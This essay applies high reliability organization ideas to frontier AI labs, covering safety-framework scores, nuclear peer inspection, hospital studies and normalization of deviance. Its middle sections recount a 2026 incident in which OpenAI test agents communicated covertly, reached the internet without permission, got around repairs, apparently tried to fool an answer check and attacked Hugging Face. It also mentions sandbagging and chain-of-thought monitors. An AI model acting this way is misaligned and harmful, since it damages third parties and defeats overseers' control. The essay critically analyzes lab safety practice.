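*Preoccupation with failure* would change how people report an odd evaluation result. Suppose a new model does much worse than its predecessor on a test of hacking skills. The test software may have a bug, or the model may be hiding what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. A busy team will be tempted to rerun the test and keep the result that looks right. It would be better to log the first result before anyone reruns the test and have someone outside the team approve the explanation. Dietterich notes that high reliability organizations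 circulate reports of anomalies widely instead of sending them up a fixed path, in the hope that the right expert will see them. The person who reported the result should get credit even if the cause was a bug.

Several frameworks allow anonymous reports and protect the people who make them, and Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, scored 90 percent on this. But those channels are mainly for staff who think the company is breaking its own rules. Staff who notice a puzzling number need a more routine way to report it.

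*Reluctance to simplify* would mean continuing to consider several explanations of such a result, and paying people to challenge the favored one. The principle also applies to the lists of dangers that developers track. Most frameworks cover two to four areas, such as biological weapons and hacking. None commits the company to a process for finding kinds of risk not yet on its list, and every company scored 10 percent or lower on that criterion.

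*Sensitivity to operations* requires somebody to know what all the company's models are doing now. This is hard because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, a developer has many models besides its public one, including half-trained versions, research models and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. A small change, such as giving a model a new tool or relaxing a filter, can also alter the risk without changing the model itself. A lab could keep a small group on duty to track current training runs, internal agents and evaluations, much as an aircraft carrier's crew tracks its aircraft.

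*Commitment to resilience* means rehearsing what to do when prevention fails. A lab could practice cutting off a model that has left its test environment, or responding to the theft of its model weights. NVIDIA promises regular safety drills in its framework. Parts of the software industry already go further. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes "chaos engineering", in which operators deliberately cause failures in a live service to practice recovering from them.

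### Checking a culture from outside

These practices depend on safety culture, the shared habits and attitudes that determine how an organization treats risk, bad news and dissent. Outsiders cannot easily observe a company's habits, even when they can read its policy.

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. On risk culture, 8 of the 12 developers scored 10 percent or lower, meaning that their frameworks barely mention the subject or leave it out. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 percent, partly for its drills and for interviewing engineers about early signs of risk. Anthropic and xAI each scored 50 percent, but on the basis of thin provisions. Anthropic required periodic training in information security,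 and xAI said it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

The scores rate companies' written policies rather than their conduct, so a company that ignored a detailed policy would do well, while one with careful staff and a terse policy would do badly. xAI's framework, for example, had promised to share evaluation results, but the company released its model Grok 4 without the usual public document on the model. The study also discloses a conflict of interest, since its authors' organization, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall.

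Still, the scores suggest that developers have examples to follow. A company that copied the best governance provisions among the 12 would score 75 percent on governance, against a median of 20 percent. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice adds some outside pressure, since it includes a measure on risk culture and developers can sign it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors should examine the whole company, including its safety culture, because an accurate assessment of one model can miss dangers in a different model, in weak security around the weights, or in how managers make decisions. The auditors would read internal records and interview staff, and the interviews might reveal a habit of cutting corners that no policy mentions. Culture changes slowly enough for periodic deep reviews, while software needs continuous monitoring.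 Such assessments of culture are rare today, and most outside evaluators test models with no more access than an ordinary user has.

An AI company could also falsify its records, as someone did at Malmstrom. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible and recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading developers. A second-level audit could find a weak culture that a company had not tried to hide.

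In September 2026 the heads of several large technology companies agreed at the White House to internal oversight, outside audits and board supervision. Steinbock (2026) objects in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* that the agreement is voluntary and has no effective means of enforcement.

### Peer inspection on the nuclear model

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj argued that AI companies should regulate themselves without waiting for governments, and that the nuclear industry has shown how. He describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel they have to follow.

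The main US example of nuclear self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in 1979 after Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some of the inspectors work at other companies' plants, so they know the job and can take good ideas back to their own plants. The team watches people at work, interviews staff and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, which makes it easier for people to speak frankly, but the chief executives of the member companies see one another's results. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

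Utilities accept this scrutiny because an accident at one plant threatens all of them. The think tank CNAS (2025) warns that a single large AI disaster could turn the public against the whole AI industry, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. Kroll and colleagues agree that nuclear power, aviation and chemicals changed once companies saw that their survival depended on safety, but find that technology companies recognize this unevenly at best. INPO also has the backing of the NRC, a government regulator that can shut down a plant.

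Utilities and AI developers are "hostages" of their peers in different ways. A utility that fears an accident at another company has a reason to help that company improve, while an AI developer that fears another company's speed has a reason to hurry. Most US utilities served separate territories when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing one another their methods. AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from a rival would see valuable secrets. The independent auditors that Brundage and colleagues propose would avoid some of this problem, but they would lack the inside knowledge that a rival's engineers have.

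Peer pressure may be weakening even in the nuclear industry. E&E News found that several nuclear startups have avoided requests to join INPO, according to Futurism.

### What happened when hospitals tried it

Hospitals have been trying to adopt high reliability practices for much longer than AI labs have. Chassin and Loeb (2013) made the case for these practices in *High-Reliability Health Care*, on behalf of the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals. They acknowledged that no hospital or health system had yet achieved consistent excellence throughout.

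Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published from 2016 to 2025 and found 11 that met their criteria. Five were snapshots at a single point in time, and only one compared hospitals that had adopted the program with hospitals that had not. They conclude that the practices are associated with better patient safety. The results for serious harm are less encouraging:

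| Hospitals | Design | Result for serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 32 children's hospitals | Before and after | Serious safety events fell 32% |
| 1 veterans' hospital | Before and after | Serious near misses fell; no significant change in actual serious events |
| 25 children's hospitals | Snapshot | No significant link with overall high reliability score |
| 18 veterans' facilities, compared with 121 others | Before and after, with a comparison group | No significant difference in serious events |

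Morales and colleagues say in their discussion that the single veterans' hospital reduced serious events, but in their results only its near misses fell. That leaves one clear success, which had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway.

*The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021), a snapshot of 25 hospitals, found less harm where safety culture scores were higher. The odds ratio was 0.63, where 1 would mean no link. This is the most hopeful result for people who stress culture, but it is weak evidence. Randall and colleagues invited 95 hospitals and could use data from only 25. They also tested the overall score and its components separately. If there were no real effects, four independent tests would have about a 19 percent chance of producing at least one result that passed the usual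 5 percent threshold. A snapshot also cannot show whether the culture reduced the harm or whether both reflected something else, such as money.

The comparison of veterans' facilities is the best test of the four. At the 18 facilities that started the program first, staff became more open about errors, with survey scores rising 4.95 points compared with 3.25 elsewhere, and they reported more safety events. But adverse events, which caused less severe harm, rose slightly at those facilities while falling at the others. Morales and colleagues suggest that people were simply reporting more of what already happened. That is plausible, but a program that made patients less safe could be defended in the same way. A lab that encourages reporting will face this problem too, and should decide in advance which harms it will count whether or not anyone reports them.

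Serious events are also so rare that any benefit is hard to detect. In the 32 children's hospitals, the rate fell from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care. A hospital with 300 occupied beds would have about eight serious events a year at the first rate and six at the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The studies show that staff attitudes and reporting can improve without a measurable drop in serious harm, but with events this rare, they do not show that the programs fail to prevent it. Morales and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, as is normal for a scoping review, and they warn that hospitals with disappointing results may not have published them.

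### Why a culture cannot be installed

Kroll and colleagues give a reason to expect mixed results when they warn against treating culture as an operating system that a company can install to reduce risk by a predictable amount. A culture can make it acceptable for a junior person to overrule a senior one, but the junior person's decision will stand only if the organization has already agreed to accept a short-term loss to avoid a larger one. Otherwise managers will argue out each case as it arises, usually close to a deadline.

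An official critic needs access to information, protection from retaliation and some real power over the decision. In experiments, people told to play devil's advocate have little effect when their dissent is not genuine or everyone treats it as a formality. Sincere dissent can also fail, as it did before the *Challenger* launch, when some engineers repeatedly warned about the cold and NASA launched anyway.

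Their example of a practice that does work is the "error budget", which engineers who run large online services often agree on with management. It sets how much failure they will tolerate over a given period. A target of 99.9 percent availability, for instance, allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once a service has used up its budget, the company delays new features until the service is reliable again. Leaders can usually override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. A lab could set similar limits on unexplained evaluation results or security breaches, and agree beforehand to stop training if it exceeds them.

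Companies have a commercial reason to keep to an error budget that they lack for many safety rules, because customers notice when a service is down and may leave. A company that skips a safety test may lose nothing for years and gain a lead over its rivals. Kroll and colleagues think that when safety conflicts with a company's interests in both the short and the long term, the commitment to safety has to come from outside forces such as regulation.

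## Doubts that frontier labs resemble high reliability organizations

Copying the habits of high reliability organizations may achieve little in a company that lacks the conditions the Berkeley group reported in them: well-understood technology, years to master it, agreed goals, outside pressure and ample resources. A commenter on a 2022 post by Raymond Arnold, which suggested that AI companies learn from such organizations, objected that borrowed checklists would become symbolic. A pilot's checklist works because people already know which omissions cause crashes, but nobody has a comparable list for training a frontier model.

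### Engineering without a specification

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used to work as a physicist at a firm whose engineers built missile guidance systems and a sensor for a probe that flew into the sun's outer atmosphere. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Byrnes (2026) says his colleagues started with an exact statement of what the device had to do and under what conditions. They then built models that predicted its performance from the tolerances of its parts, and compared those predictions with measurements from many tests. Passing the tests was not enough, because a mismatch between predictions and measurements could reveal something the models had left out.

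Byrnes gives two answers on whether this could work for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. The first is no, because an AGI that founded and ran a company would be valuable for doing things nobody had thought of, so nobody could specify its actions in advance. In 1994, even Jeff Bezos could not have written instructions for running a cloud computing business.

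Byrnes's second answer is that it had better work eventually. At some point AGIs will have their first real chance to take power irreversibly, and developers cannot rehearse that safely, just as his colleagues could not test their sensor inside the sun's atmosphere. Only a deep understanding of the system would justify extrapolating from safe tests to that situation. The specification would presumably have to cover an AI's motives rather than its actions, and Byrnes does not know how to write one. He adds that AI companies seem to lack the capability, culture and time for such work, and generally the desire too. He offers little evidence for this beyond a 2017 essay.

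One reader replied that developers could still aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks. Byrnes compared this to testing a car only on a warm, dry indoor track. Another reader suggested that many copies of an AI could check one another, which might make a reliable whole from unreliable parts. This is the old argument for redundancy, and it depends on the copies failing independently. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents found one another during an OpenAI test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company. Nearly all were copies of one model. Some agents refused to take part, so the copies did not all fail together, but their failures were far from independent.

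### What OpenAI knew, and when

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and two of its researchers wrote the account with one from Redwood Research.

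| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Agent activity knocked out an internal server. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it |
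| July 7 | OpenAI let the tests restart |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to connect its tests with the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Work resumed on July 7 because responders believed they had fixed the problem. They had rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw they knew about and withdrawn the credentials that agents had misused. But they had treated the episode as a software security fault, and the agents' behavior had not changed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders of the July response were unaware of the message board, although another team had seen signs of it in May. The June responders had also identified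 it, so the company had two chances to pass the information on. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. It ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to work out that its own agents were responsible. It stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25, and four days later found and shut down another version from the same family.

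METR's account agrees with OpenAI's on the July 4 outage, the investigation that followed and the approval to restart. This is only partial confirmation, since METR learned some of it from OpenAI and read just one agent transcript from before the server was rebuilt. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and METR's remit did not include OpenAI's response to the incident. The public therefore knows about the missed warnings mainly because OpenAI admitted them. OpenAI had little reason to invent them, but outsiders cannot tell what it might have left out.

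### The original conditions, one by one

Labs fall furthest short of high reliability organizations in technical knowledge. OpenAI learned only afterwards that unauthorized communication between agents had increased during a training run that helped produce the main model. It also found 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and some may be impossible.

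Labs do have one useful source of information in the chain of thought, the text in which current models write out much of their reasoning. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of misbehavior.

The technology is also far from stable. A carrier crew could practice much the same routine for years, but OpenAI was still training the main model in May and June. The agents then found a way around the July repairs within about a day. Unlike a reactor, agents can look for a new way around a repair, so experience with one failure may protect a lab less than it protected the Berkeley group's organizations. Labs can choose to slow down, though. OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models intended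 for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

Agreement about goals is harder to judge. Everyone in air traffic control knows that a collision is a failure. ExploitGym was supposed to produce hacking, so staff who saw suspicious activity had to decide whether something had gone wrong or the test was working. OpenAI accepts that such behavior does not always fit its existing categories of safety or security incident. Under its new rules, staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rules clarify what counts as failure, at least for dangers the monitors can detect.

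Outside pressure rose sharply after the attack. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. By contrast, outsiders were watching the organizations in the Berkeley study before anything went wrong. Nolan (2026) writes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that it is still up to the labs how much they disclose when something goes wrong.

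Even METR depends on companies inviting it in, whereas a government nuclear inspector does not need an invitation. METR's investigators acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other developers from inviting them in, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

Labs most resemble high reliability organizations in having spare resources. OpenAI had the resources to stop training runs, move staff to safety work and give METR roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. But these resources did not ensure protection. The company did not run its chain-of-thought monitors on the tests that led to the attack, even though it already used them on much of its other work.

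### Drifting away from the rules

A lab that started with good rules could gradually stop following them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept departures from safety norms because nothing bad has followed so far. She developed the idea by studying the loss of *Challenger* in 1986. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her account and applies it to AI labs.

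Engineers had seen erosion in the shuttle's booster seals on earlier flights and documented it openly. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in the cold. By then the burden of proof had reversed, and they were expected to show that the launch was unsafe. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. In Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe.

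The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, too few flights to justify that confidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 24 successes ruled out only failure rates above about one in eight.

Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind such drift and argue that all four are at work in AI development:

- *Production pressure* comes from competition among labs and between the United States and China.
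- *False assurance from prior success* turns each release without a disaster into an argument for the next one, even when the next model is more capable.
- *Structural secrecy* keeps warnings from people who could act on them. Nobody has to hide anything, because the division of labor and the chain of command are enough.
- *Erosion of independent oversight* leaves companies checking themselves. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and labs likewise write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

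The July incident is a good example of structural secrecy, since one team's observation in May did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. It is a weaker example of normalization, because those leaders apparently did not know that agents were communicating without permission and so had not grown used to it. The June 27 decision to let the test continue is closer to normalization, but a single decision cannot show a gradual change in standards.

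Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented these failures thoroughly. They acknowledge that such cases can show how drift leads to disaster, but not how often. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization in every industry it covered, including aviation and nuclear power. If industries with good safety records also drift, finding drift in a lab does not show how likely a disaster is.

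They also concede that people in AI safety are more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, and that the evidence so far would also fit companies that are learning. They suggest that changes to labs' safety policies should follow new safety information if labs are learning, but follow competitors' moves and become more permissive if labs are drifting. Anthropic loosened a rule when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, while OpenAI's 30-minute rule tightened one after an accident. Two changes are too few to show whether labs are learning or drifting, but labs publish enough of their policies for researchers to start testing this now.

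### Three readings of the July incident

The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the attack as an accident to learn from. It cites as a precedent the Morris worm of 1988, a graduate student's experiment that got out of control and infected about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. Five weeks later, officials announced a national emergency response team for computer security, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took about 15 years. On this view, accidents that do limited damage and leave clear evidence are valuable, and banning whole categories of experiments would be a mistake.

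Perrow's policy advice rested on weighing accidents against the cost of redesigning a technology, so the essay is wrong that he did not consider whether society might accept some accidents because redesign would cost more. The larger difficulty is that OpenAI had already had an accident that did little harm and left clear evidence, the July 4 outage, and restarted the tests without understanding it.

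Learning from incidents also requires someone to collect them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) think that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the attack. They do not consider the general problem solved, because more capable agents will need better controls. But they want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, so that companies use the tools that exist. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. OpenAI's failure to run its existing monitors on these tests is strong evidence for their view. However, an alarm from those monitors might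 not have led anyone to stop the test, since staff received an alarm on June 27 and let the test continue.

Nguyen and colleagues hold OpenAI's management responsible. They object to calling the agents "rogue" because the word directs investigators toward the model's behavior and away from the people who set its goals and limits, which could help the company's legal defense. They count 64 days from the first observation in May to the shutdown of the last model version in July. Their emphasis on decisions is useful, but parts of their timeline are harsher than the evidence supports. They say the May signs were "ignored", but OpenAI has disclosed only that a team saw them and that the July leaders did not know about them. They also list METR's figures of 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the June 27 alert. METR counted those on a message board that agents created on July 8, so staff in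 June had not seen activity on that scale.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think companies should be liable for what their agents do, so they nearly agree with Nguyen and colleagues on the main point. Both accounts fit the evidence better than the claim that this was a normal accident.

The incident meets part of Perrow's definition of a system accident. Several separate weaknesses combined in a way OpenAI had not expected. They included tasks that may have been impossible, agents with very large computing budgets, and safeguards that depended on one shared server. According to METR, the agents were trying to fool a check on their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Few people would have predicted that agents would attack another company for that reason.

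But a system accident also has to unfold faster than the operators can understand it, and OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first observation and the break-in. Stopping the tests would have meant losing time and computing power but would have endangered nobody, and OpenAI did pause some of them in early July. In Perrow's terms, the system was complex but loosely coupled, at least until the final days, which makes it closer to a university than to a nuclear plant. Perrow also reserved the term "system accident" for cases where everyone had tried very hard to be safe. OpenAI had not used its monitors on these tests, so by his standards this was a preventable management failure.

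That judgment may not hold for future incidents. On July 11, hundreds of agents joined the attack within hours of the first success. If agents can go from a first unauthorized step to serious damage before staff can understand an alert, labs will have the tight coupling that Perrow warned about.

### What happens to people who object

High reliability organizations depend on staff who report bad news. Several safety researchers have left frontier labs and complained publicly. Barkett and colleagues propose studying their accounts for signs of falling standards. These accounts are worth collecting, but people who leave in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

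In the most recent dispute, which followed directly from the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the three wrote to the company's safety oversight groups to say they feared the firings had chilled a culture of open disagreement. Korbak, whose job included communicating with METR, said the company had objected to how he did so. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

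OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also sent staff an internal memo, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

The public evidence does not show who is right. Nguyen and colleagues call the firings telling because the researchers had raised alarms, but someone can raise a valid alarm and also mishandle confidential material. Some evidence favors OpenAI. The researchers' own letter describes a culture that had encouraged people to speak freely, and METR's investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and found many of them forthcoming.

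The firings could discourage reporting even if OpenAI's account is accurate. OpenAI's public statement did not explain what the researchers had disclosed, so staff who deal with outside investigators may find it safest to say less. The company could reduce that risk by describing the kind of disclosure that broke its rules, without revealing confidential details.
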